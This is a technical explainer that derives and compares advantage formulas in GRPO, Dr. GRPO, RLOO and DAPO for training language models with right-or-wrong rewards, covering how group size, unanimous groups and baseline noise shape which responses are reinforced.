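# How group size and baseline noise in GRPO shape which behaviors are reinforced on ambiguous prompts

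## How group-relative training turns right-or-wrong marks into credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models, most often on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer. The model answers the same prompt several times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Reinforcement learning here means that the model learns from its own scored attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, which is older and takes less compute, the model learns to imitate answers that a person or a stronger model wrote. Researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the score comes from an automatic check.

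This average comes from very few answers. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that practitioners usually choose 8 or 16 per prompt by convention rather than by calculation. With so few, an answer's credit depends partly on which other answers happened to be sampled with it.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A training step begins with a prompt and G complete responses to it, including their reasoning, where G is the group size.

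A verifier then marks each response 1 or 0. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs tests. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) uses a typical rule, giving 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The trainer averages the G marks to get the baseline. Each response's advantage is its mark minus the baseline, and standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the marks. An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The trainer then samples new responses from the updated model for the next step.

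This works only when a group is mixed, meaning it has both right and wrong responses, because a unanimous group, all right or all wrong, gives no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on running such training with a few processors, describes a search agent that learned nothing at first because its queries were all malformed, so every response failed the format check and got the same reward. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed the check and the agent began to learn, with the reward function unchanged.

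### The policy-gradient rule

GRPO belongs to the policy-gradient family of algorithms. For each sampled response, the trainer works out which small change in the parameters would make that response more probable, multiplies the change by how good the response was, and averages the results. As a formula:

∇J = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and r(y) is its reward. J is the expected reward. With right-or-wrong marks, J equals p, the policy's probability of success on the prompt. E is the average over responses drawn from π, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest.

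Lambert (2025) gives the derivation in full in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · r(y) over all possible responses, so its gradient is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y | x). That sum has too many terms to compute, but replacing ∇π with the equivalent π · ∇ log π turns it into an average over the policy's own responses, which the trainer can estimate from however many samples it has drawn. The verifier can be any program, since the formula uses only its output.

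With the raw reward in the formula, this is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Its estimate is right on average and very noisy.

### Why a baseline does no harm

The usual remedy for the noise is to replace r(y) with r(y) − b, where b is a baseline. This looks as if it should change what the policy learns, because a response that earned nothing now gets a push downward. On average it changes nothing, provided that b does not depend on the sampled response. The extra term is

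b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇(1) = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Making one response more likely takes probability from the others, and when responses are sampled from the policy itself, the gradients of their log-probabilities cancel exactly on average.

Suppose a policy gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and both are correct, so there is nothing to learn. If the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of A, then a raw reward of 1 pushes that parameter by +0.1 whenever A comes up and by −0.9 whenever B does. The average push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, but any single draw still moves the policy toward the response it just produced. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward removes each push without changing the average.

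A baseline is meant to reduce noise, and a good one is close to the policy's expected reward on the prompt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) takes this expected reward as the target. Under binary marks it is p, which the trainer has to estimate.

### From a learned critic to the group average

Before GRPO, the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its estimate from a second neural network, the value model or critic, that trains alongside the policy and predicts the final reward from each point in a response. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) counted up to four models in memory at once under PPO: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and a reward model.

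Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and had two complaints about the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it is expensive. And the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier one. Their replacement was the average reward of several responses to the same question:

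Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The 2024 set-up drew 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Most current set-ups use the same formula, but with considerably smaller groups and a verifier in place of the reward model.

Two other parts of the algorithm limit how far the policy moves. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability any further once the ratio of its new value to its old one passes a set limit in that direction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the policy drifts from the frozen reference copy, though many RLVR recipes now omit it.

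### Two close relatives

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the subtraction and drops the division by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

It also drops a separate division by response length, which they blamed for wrong answers growing ever longer.

The other relative is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a method from 2019 that Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference training for language models. Its baseline for response i is the average mark of the other G − 1 responses:

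Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ = (sum of the other marks) / (G − 1)

The reason for leaving one out lies in the condition on baselines. A baseline must not depend on the response it judges, and the plain group mean does depend on it: a correct response raises the very average that the trainer compares it with. This sounds like a flaw in GRPO, but the damage turns out to be a constant. The sum of all the marks is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the group mean is that sum divided by G, and

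rᵢ − mean = rᵢ − (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

The group-mean advantage is therefore the leave-one-out advantage times (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight and 1/2 for a group of two. This factor is the same for every response and every prompt, so a higher learning rate makes up for it. If we ignore length and clipping, Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by this constant.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, because each group's standard deviation depends on how many of its responses were right.

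The name "GRPO" doesn't reliably identify the formula an experiment used. "GRPO is not a special RL algorithm," Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter post that shows the GRPO and RLOO advantages side by side in a few nearly identical lines of code. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics reasoning, names GRPO as its algorithm but has no KL penalty and subtracts only the mean, which makes its advantage that of Dr. GRPO by the definitions above. Readers therefore have to check the formula to know whether a finding about "GRPO" may depend on dividing by the standard deviation.

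### A group of eight

Take a group of G = 8 in which k = 2 responses are correct. The mean mark is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Without the division the numbers are smaller and their ratio is the same:

| Method | Each of the 2 correct responses | Each of the 6 wrong responses |
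|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |

The eight advantages in every row add up to zero, apart from rounding. The two correct responses together get as much upward push as the six wrong ones get downward, so each correct response's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as each wrong one's.

The credit a response gets also depends on the other responses in its group. If one of the six wrong responses had been correct, the mean would be 0.375, and a correct response would get +1.29 instead of +1.73 for the same text. If all eight responses had received the same mark, the GRPO formula would give zero divided by zero. The convention is to set every advantage in such a group to zero (*One Offset, Two Directions*, 2026).

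### The same credit for every token

Every token in the correct response, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, receives the same advantage of +1.73. If a correct response contains a false step, training makes that step more likely too. If a wrong response has an error only in its last line, the good lines before it still receive −0.58. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls this coarse credit assignment and treats it as a consequence of doing without a critic, since PPO's critic can give each token its own value.

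The harm from giving every token in a response the same credit depends on the task. Ahmadian and colleagues found that treating an entire response as one action did not reduce quality when they trained models on human preferences for summaries and chat replies. It probably does more harm in long derivations, because a response can reach the right number despite a bad step among dozens of sound ones. Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO with finer credit, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the later ones. This version needs a model that can judge steps, which the right-or-wrong marks of RLVR don't provide.

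### Two kinds of ambiguous prompt

Chance matters most on ambiguous prompts, and these come in two sorts.

One case is a mathematics problem that the policy solves a third of the time. The verifier checks responses against a fixed answer, so the uncertainty lies in whether the policy finds a working approach. The group in the table could easily come from such a problem. With p = 1/3, eight responses contain exactly two correct ones about 27% of the time, and exactly three just as often. The credit differs between these two outcomes even though the prompt and the policy are the same.

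The other case is forecasting an outcome that itself varies. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a given feature of the cell. The model answered with a percentage from 1 to 99, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the recorded result. Biological experiments are noisy, so even an ideal forecaster would often answer with something like 60%.

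Suppose an effect has a 60% chance of appearing, and one response forecasts 60% while another forecasts 90%. The 90% forecast scores better if the effect appears (−0.11 against −0.51) and much worse if it doesn't (−2.30 against −0.92). Over many repetitions, the 60% forecast has the better average score, −0.67 against −0.98. But in six experiments out of ten, the overconfident response gets the higher reward and therefore the higher advantage.

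Luck enters at different points in these two examples, and a larger group helps with only one of them. On the mathematics problem, luck decides which responses the policy draws, and more draws bring the group's average closer to p. On the forecast, the trainer scores every response in the group against the same recorded result, so if that result was a fluke, sixty more responses would not average it away.

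### What a mark leaves open

Even when the answer is certain and the verifier makes no mistakes, a mark of 1 doesn't show which part of the response earned it. *One Offset, Two Directions* points out that responses with equal rewards receive equal advantages, however much they differ. One of the two correct responses in the group of eight might derive the result while the other guesses it from the look of the problem, yet both get an advantage of +1.73. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from their training set because a model can reach the right option through wrong reasoning.

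Over many groups, a behavior becomes more common if it appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. Within one small group, it can be reinforced by chance. For example, a habit such as opening with a restatement of the problem might appear in half of all responses and have no effect on success. In the group of eight, both correct responses will have it a quarter of the time. If three of the six wrong ones also have it, the advantages of the responses with the habit add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.7, and the update makes the habit more common.

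## How the split of right and wrong answers sets the size of the credit

The advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 in the group of eight depend only on the group size G and the number of correct responses k.

### The two possible advantages

With k ones and G − k zeros, the mean mark is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The GRPO formula then gives every correct response

A₊ = (1 − k/G) / (√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k)

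and every wrong response

A₋ = (0 − k/G) / (√(k(G − k))/G) = −√(k/(G − k))

The sizes of the credit for correct and wrong responses are reciprocals, so if a correct response gets +3, a wrong one gets −1/3. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as some setups do, doesn't change the credit, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling.

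In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derived the large-group form, in which the true success probability p replaces k/G. A correct response gets a credit of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The credit is therefore larger in magnitude for the rarer outcome, which is a success on prompts the policy usually fails and a failure on prompts it usually solves.

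Mroueh also calculated the effect of repeated rounds of this training, assuming a trainer that knows p exactly, doesn't clip, and fully optimizes the policy in each round against a KL penalty of strength β. Each round sets the log-odds of success about 1/(β√(p(1 − p))) above those of the reference model, where p is the success rate from the previous round. With β = 1 and a reference model that succeeds 20% of the time, the success rate settles at about 68%. This solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so a sound derivation and a guess that both earn a reward of 1 keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Any change in that ratio must come from something the calculation leaves out, such as small groups or parameters shared between responses.

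### The update for the whole prompt

An advantage belongs to one response. The parameters move by the average, over the group, of each advantage times that response's score vector, the gradient s = ∇ log π(y | x) from the policy-gradient rule. Write s̄₊ for the mean score vector of the correct responses and s̄₋ for that of the wrong ones. The prompt's whole update is then

g = (1/G) · [ k · √((G − k)/k) · s̄₊ − (G − k) · √(k/(G − k)) · s̄₋ ]

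Both products, k · √((G − k)/k) and (G − k) · √(k/(G − k)), equal √(k(G − k)), so

g = (√(k(G − k))/G) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, σ, which GRPO also divides by to compute the advantages. Bay and Yearick call this formula the group-standard-deviation identity and used it in July 2026 to derive most of the finite-group results below. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng had already stated the formula in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* in October 2025, and they credited a May 2025 paper with Wenlong Deng as first author.

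Dr. GRPO's advantages are σ times as large, so its update is σ² · (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

### More credit for the response, a smaller update for the prompt

It is easy to confuse the credit of one response with the update of the whole prompt, and they can move in opposite directions. For a group of 16:

| Correct responses | GRPO: advantage of each | GRPO: factor on the prompt's update | Dr. GRPO: advantage of each | Dr. GRPO: factor on the prompt's update |
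|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In a group of 16, a lone correct response has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct response in an evenly split group. But the factor on the prompt's update is about half as large, 0.24 compared with 0.50. In the even split, eight correct responses share an upward push of 0.50, or about 0.06 each, while the lone correct response receives the full 0.24.

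Dropping the division weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it. Under Dr. GRPO, the lone success still gets 1.9 times the credit of a success in the split group (0.94 against 0.50), because subtracting a low average leaves more credit for each success. The prompt's update falls further, to less than a quarter of the split group's.

*What Broke & Why* conflates the size of a single response's advantage with the factor on the whole prompt. It describes a group of eight that splits 7–1 and concludes that the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". That is true only of the one response in the minority, whose advantage has a size of 2.65. The other seven get only 0.38 each, and the factor on the whole prompt is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for a 4–4 split.

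The length of the update also depends on the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋, not just on σ. When only one response succeeds, s̄₊ is that response's score vector, so the accidents of its wording are not averaged out with those of other successes. If score vectors vary as much among correct responses as among wrong ones, the random part of a GRPO update has the same expected size for every k in a mixed group, because the squared advantages always add up to G. The useful part, which comes from the average difference between correct and wrong responses, grows with σ. A group of 16 with one success therefore gives about half as much signal as an even split, with the same expected amount of noise.

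Clipping doesn't protect against a large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping restricts the ratio of new to old probability, not the advantage. In the first update after sampling, that ratio is 1, so the update uses the full advantage of 3.87, whether the lone success came from sound reasoning or luck.

### How often a group gives no update

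At k = 0 or k = G, σ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The chance of all G responses being right is p^G and the chance of all being wrong is (1 − p)^G, so a group is unanimous with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a group of eight, the chance that the answers are all right or all wrong is under 1% when the policy solves the prompt half the time. It is 43% when the success rate p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95.

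How much training this wastes depends on how many prompts the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of competition and textbook problems. The collection records how often the small open model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts at each of 215,608 problems.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
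| Unanimous groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits these data well. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on another 7.2%. Bay and Yearick treat these 11.2% as unanimous at any group size, which is too strong. A problem with a true success rate of 1% would produce 64 straight failures more than half the time, and a large enough group would sometimes include a success.

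These solve rates are for one fixed model, but the shares of mixed groups in real training are similar. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with groups of eight and counted mixed groups over the whole run. On mathematics, 45.8% of groups were mixed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On logic puzzles, the figures were 37.2% and 42.8%. The remaining groups, roughly half or more in each case, had no effect on the policy.

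### DAPO's answer: discard and draw again

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that never trains on groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Without this rule, the number of prompts with only correct responses kept rising during training. Those prompts took up places in each batch without contributing to the update, which left fewer useful prompts and made the average update noisier.

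Their remedy, dynamic sampling, draws 16 responses for each prompt in a batch, throws out every group that is all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. They tested it on Qwen2.5-32B as the last of several changes to GRPO. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 42% with the earlier changes and to 50% with dynamic sampling. They found that training took about as long overall, because the model needed fewer steps and a batch has to wait for its longest responses anyway.

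Ellison and colleagues saw much less benefit from dynamic sampling, which raised average accuracy in their mathematics runs from 37.7% to 38.5% for the smaller model and from 48.1% to 48.7% for the larger. The two papers differ in their models, other settings and details of the method, so 8 points is not a safe estimate of the effect of discarding alone.

Discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong means sampling more responses. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) train robot controllers, for which every attempt is costly. They calculate the expected number of responses per usable group as G/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G), where G is the group size and p is the probability of a right answer. At p = 0.1 or 0.9, discarding multiplies the number of responses by 1.76 for groups of eight and by 2.91 for groups of four.

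*Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes a different sampling scheme, argues that *dynamic sampling* biases training toward problems of middling difficulty because it discards unanimous groups, which hard prompts are bound to yield. But plain GRPO has the same bias, since unanimous groups have no effect there either. The bias comes from the group size. If dynamic sampling replaces the discarded groups with new prompts from the same pool, hard and easy prompts keep the same shares of the total update, and the batch just contains more useful groups.

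Redrawing the *same* prompt until its group is mixed, however, does change the shares. With groups of eight, a prompt at p = 0.05 normally gives an update about one time in three, but with redrawing it gives one every time. Papers call both versions "dynamic sampling".

Choosing prompts before generating any responses avoids the waste. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, used a small predictor to estimate the policy's success on 24 candidate prompts. They trained on the six with estimates nearest 1/2 and two others chosen at random, with eight responses each. For the same number of generated tokens, this gained 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Choosing at random from the same candidates did not reproduce the gain. This fits the identity, since σ is largest for an even split. However, ordinary GRPO with twice the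 initial learning rate came within half a point, so much of the benefit may come from larger updates early in training.

### Which prompts count for more

Dividing by σ changes how much each prompt counts. This is easiest to see in very large groups, where k/G is close to p and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)).

The success probability p is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses. It follows that the average score vector of a correct response is ∇p/p, and that of a wrong response is −∇p/(1 − p). Their difference is ∇p/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by σ for GRPO and by σ² for Dr. GRPO gives

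GRPO: ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Dr. GRPO: ∇p

Dr. GRPO thus optimizes the success probability p, averaged over prompts, while GRPO optimizes 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived this in October 2025, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives it independently. Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to put proportions on a scale where sampling error is about the same everywhere.

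GRPO weights a small improvement in p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% therefore gets a little over twice the weight of raising it from 50% to 51%, whereas Dr. GRPO weights the two equally. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this the question-level difficulty bias and gives it as a reason for dropping the division by the standard deviation. It also notes that reinforcement learning more commonly normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which gives every prompt the same divisor.

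GRPO favors prompts with very low or very high success rates only relative to Dr. GRPO. These prompts still tend to get smaller updates than evenly balanced ones under both methods, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation only narrows the gap. Using the Big-Math solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would get 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO in the large-group limit.

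GRPO's weighting is also symmetric, so a prompt the policy almost always solves counts as much as one it almost always fails. A trainer who wants to emphasize hard problems needs another method, such as sampling each problem in proportion to its failure rate, as in Kimi k1.5's training.

Researchers do not agree that any of these weightings is better. Davis and Recht "do not see a reason to prefer" any of them to plain success probability. For a single prompt, the choice changes only the speed of learning, because 2 arcsin √p rises whenever p does. A flexible enough model, fully trained, would solve every prompt under either objective. The choice matters when prompts compete for the same parameters and training stops early, as in most real runs, but the theory does not establish which objective is better in general under those conditions.

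### What a small group does to the weighting

Davis and Recht also give the exact weight for a group of any size G. The weight is the advantage a response would get if it were correct minus the advantage it would get if it were wrong. They compute this difference with the marks of the other G − 1 responses held fixed, then average it over the possible values of those marks.

On a prompt the model almost never answers correctly, the other responses in the group are almost certainly all wrong. A correct response would then get √(G − 1) and a wrong one would get 0, so the weight is bounded, although the arcsine formula suggests it grows without limit. For groups of eight, the weight peaks at 2.65, only 1.4 times its value of 1.86 for an evenly balanced prompt. For groups of 64, the peak is about four times the value for an evenly balanced prompt. With two or three responses, every mixed group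 has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only changes the step size, and GRPO follows the gradient of plain success probability, as Dr. GRPO does.

Bay and Yearick look at the same effect from the other side and ask how large a group must be to behave like an infinite one. Averaged over groups, σ falls short of √(p(1 − p)), and the fraction reached is roughly

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

Setting the shortfall to ε and solving for G gives their group-size law, G ≥ 1/(8εp(1 − p)). The table shows the exact group size for each target, with the law's estimate in brackets.

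| Success probability | 90% of the limit | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

The usual group of eight reaches 93% of the limit for an evenly balanced prompt and only 54% for one at p = 0.05. The estimate is too low for small groups when p is near 0 or 1 because it doesn't fully account for unanimous groups.

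Bay and Yearick conclude that one fixed group size gives too many responses to medium prompts and too few to hard ones. That follows only if the aim is GRPO's large-group objective. Under Dr. GRPO, the average update is (G − 1)/G of its large-group limit at every difficulty, so the group size needed to get close to that limit doesn't depend on difficulty. The table also describes only the average size of the update. A group of 11 that reaches 95% of the limit on average can still give a poor estimate of p in any one draw.

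### A simulated run on 6,000 prompts

To test whether these formulas hold as a policy changes, Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts. They represented each policy as a single number, the log-odds of answering its prompt correctly, and took the starting values from the Big-Math solve rates. They ran 150 steps with groups of eight under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a version of DAPO that redraws unanimous groups.

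The share of unanimous groups matched p^G + (1 − p)^G almost exactly (R² = 0.999) and rose toward one as the policy learned to solve more prompts. GRPO put 17.0% of its total update on the extreme prompts and Dr. GRPO put 14.3%, a much smaller gap than in the large-group limit. By the end, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was even faster but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

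The simulation draws its marks at random with probability p, as the formula assumes, so their agreement on unanimous groups is mostly a check on the arithmetic. Some of GRPO's lead on hard prompts may come from its longer steps, which are at least twice as long as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate because σ is never above 0.5. Each prompt also has its own parameter, so progress on one can't help or hurt another, and the simulation leaves out the competition between prompts that makes the weighting matter. Bay and Yearick trained no language model, and they name a full training run that logs these quantities at several group sizes as the next test. A later section covers training runs that vary G.

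### Reused samples and partial credit

The identity is exact only for the first update after sampling. Many trainers reuse their samples, and Yu and colleagues made 16 updates for each round of sampling. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses, and clipping may stop updates from pushing some tokens' probabilities further. A KL penalty adds a separate term to the gradient. Standard GRPO's division by response length matters less because it rescales the individual score vectors without changing σ.

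The two-valued advantages also require right-or-wrong marks. With binary marks and groups of eight, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.50 in every mixed group, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. Partial credit removes that bound. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward is the fraction of 40 people who named the item it suggests. If one response in a group matches a single person's choice and the rest match nobody's, its reward is only 1/40, but σ is proportionally small, so the response gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. In one run with such averaged rewards and no control on response length, Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps. A different model, with length control, trained normally on the same kind of reward, so the extreme amplification is a worst case.

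## How far a small group misjudges the average

GRPO estimates p, the policy's true probability of success, from the share of correct responses in the group, k/G. A single response's 0-or-1 reward has variance p(1 − p), so the average over G independent responses has variance p(1 − p)/G. When p is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for a group of eight and 0.06 for a group of 64. Halving the error takes four times as many responses.

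An error in the baseline shifts every advantage in the group by the same amount. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the estimated advantage minus the true one is

(rᵢ − k/G) − (rᵢ − p) = p − k/G

Suppose p is 0.5 but only two of the eight responses succeed. Each correct response then gets +0.75 instead of +0.5, and each wrong one gets −0.25 instead of −0.5. At this p, the success rate in a group of eight differs from p by at least 0.25 in 29% of groups.

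*CoRPO* (2025), which proposes a different baseline, points out that a group average below the policy's average inflates every advantage in the group, and that this happens in about half of all groups. With graded rewards, a response that is worse than the policy's average can then get a positive advantage. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because the group average k/G always lies between 0 and 1, so a correct response can get too much or too little credit but never negative credit.

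### How much noise the baseline adds

The leave-one-out baseline is easiest to analyze, because it is independent of the response it judges. The variances of the mark and the baseline simply add up:

Var(rᵢ − bᵢ) = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/(G − 1) = p(1 − p) · G/(G − 1)

If p were known exactly, the variance would be p(1 − p), so estimating the baseline multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1). *RLFTSim* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, repeats this derivation for its own reward and notes that the factor is never above 2.

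| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variance from estimating the baseline | 100% | 33% | 14% | 7% | 2% |

Subtracting the plain group mean gives an advantage, rᵢ − k/G, with variance p(1 − p) · (G − 1)/G, which is lower than the p(1 − p) from subtracting the true average p. The variance is lower because every advantage is smaller by the factor (G − 1)/G than it would be if each reward were compared with the mean of the other G − 1. Once the learning rate is raised to compensate, the effective variance at G = 8 is about 14% higher than with the true average.

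The same holds for the gradient, which is what actually moves the policy. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrote the leave-one-out update as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair contributes

½ (sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

and s is a response's score vector. Two responses with the same mark contribute nothing, so a group of eight with two successes learns from 12 of its 28 pairs. They then split the error of this average in two. The larger part falls as 1/G and is exactly the error that a trainer with a perfect baseline would have. The noise of the baseline adds only a term that falls as 1/G².

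Baseline noise accounts for roughly 1/G of the total variance if score vectors are about equally long for right and wrong responses and the average gradient is small compared with any single response's contribution. That share is half at G = 2 and an eighth at G = 8. At G = 8, the other seven eighths come from the random sampling of responses, and knowing p exactly would not remove them.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, make a similar argument about larger groups. Even at p = 0.5, where the error is largest, going from 8 to 16 responses only reduces the typical error of the leave-one-out baseline from 0.19 to 0.13. If the number of responses per batch is fixed, doubling the group size also halves the number of different prompts. Any method that samples several responses per prompt gets the benefit of averaging over more responses, whatever its baseline. They did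 not test this argument with larger groups.

Xu and Ding (2025) are much more critical of the group baseline, and in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* they replace it with one built from earlier training steps. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, they estimate that GRPO's variance is about 1.97 times that of their method. Most of this comes from a factor of 1.76 for unanimous groups. For the leave-one-out estimator, at least, that factor counts the same loss twice, because the calculation above already includes unanimous groups, whose advantages are zero. With that estimator and G = 8, the variance is 8/7 times what a perfect baseline would give, at every p.

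They also measured the variance of the advantages while training Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. In GRPO's mixed groups, this variance was higher than that of raw rewards with no baseline. However, the measurement left out unanimous groups, which contained between 60% and more than 80% of GRPO's responses. The remaining groups come disproportionately from prompts with uncertain outcomes, where rewards vary most, so the comparison overstates the noise from the baseline.

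### Mixed groups err in one direction

Looking only at mixed groups also changes the average of the baseline. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, start from the fact that only these groups change the policy. Over all groups, k/G is right on average. On a hard prompt, though, most unanimous groups are all wrong and have an average of 0. Leaving them out raises the average of the rest:

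E[k/G | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

| True success probability | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Easy prompts are the mirror image: at p = 0.9, the average baseline in mixed groups of eight is 0.82.

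Their Theorem 1 states this in terms of advantages. In a mixed group of any size, the expected advantage estimate is below the true advantage when p is under 0.5, above it when p is over 0.5, and equal to it only at 0.5. This holds for both correct and wrong responses, so on a hard prompt a correct response gets too little credit and a wrong one gets too large a penalty.

They also calculated how often the baseline of a mixed group is too high on hard prompts, assuming that all success probabilities in the range are equally common:

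| Group size | p between 0 and 0.25 | p between 0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 6 | 83% | 69% |
| 8 | 78% | 64% |

When p is below 1/G, the baseline of a mixed group is always too high, because a single success already puts it at 1/G.

Yang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially with G as long as p stays away from 0 and 1, while ordinary sampling error shrinks only as 1/√G. At G = 8, the bias is 0.018 for p = 0.3, about a ninth of the typical sampling error, and 0.076 for p = 0.1, where the sampling error is 0.106. The bias therefore matters mainly for small groups on very hard or very easy prompts.

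### What a correct response gets

A corollary in the revised version of the paper gives the average advantage separately for correct and wrong responses in mixed groups:

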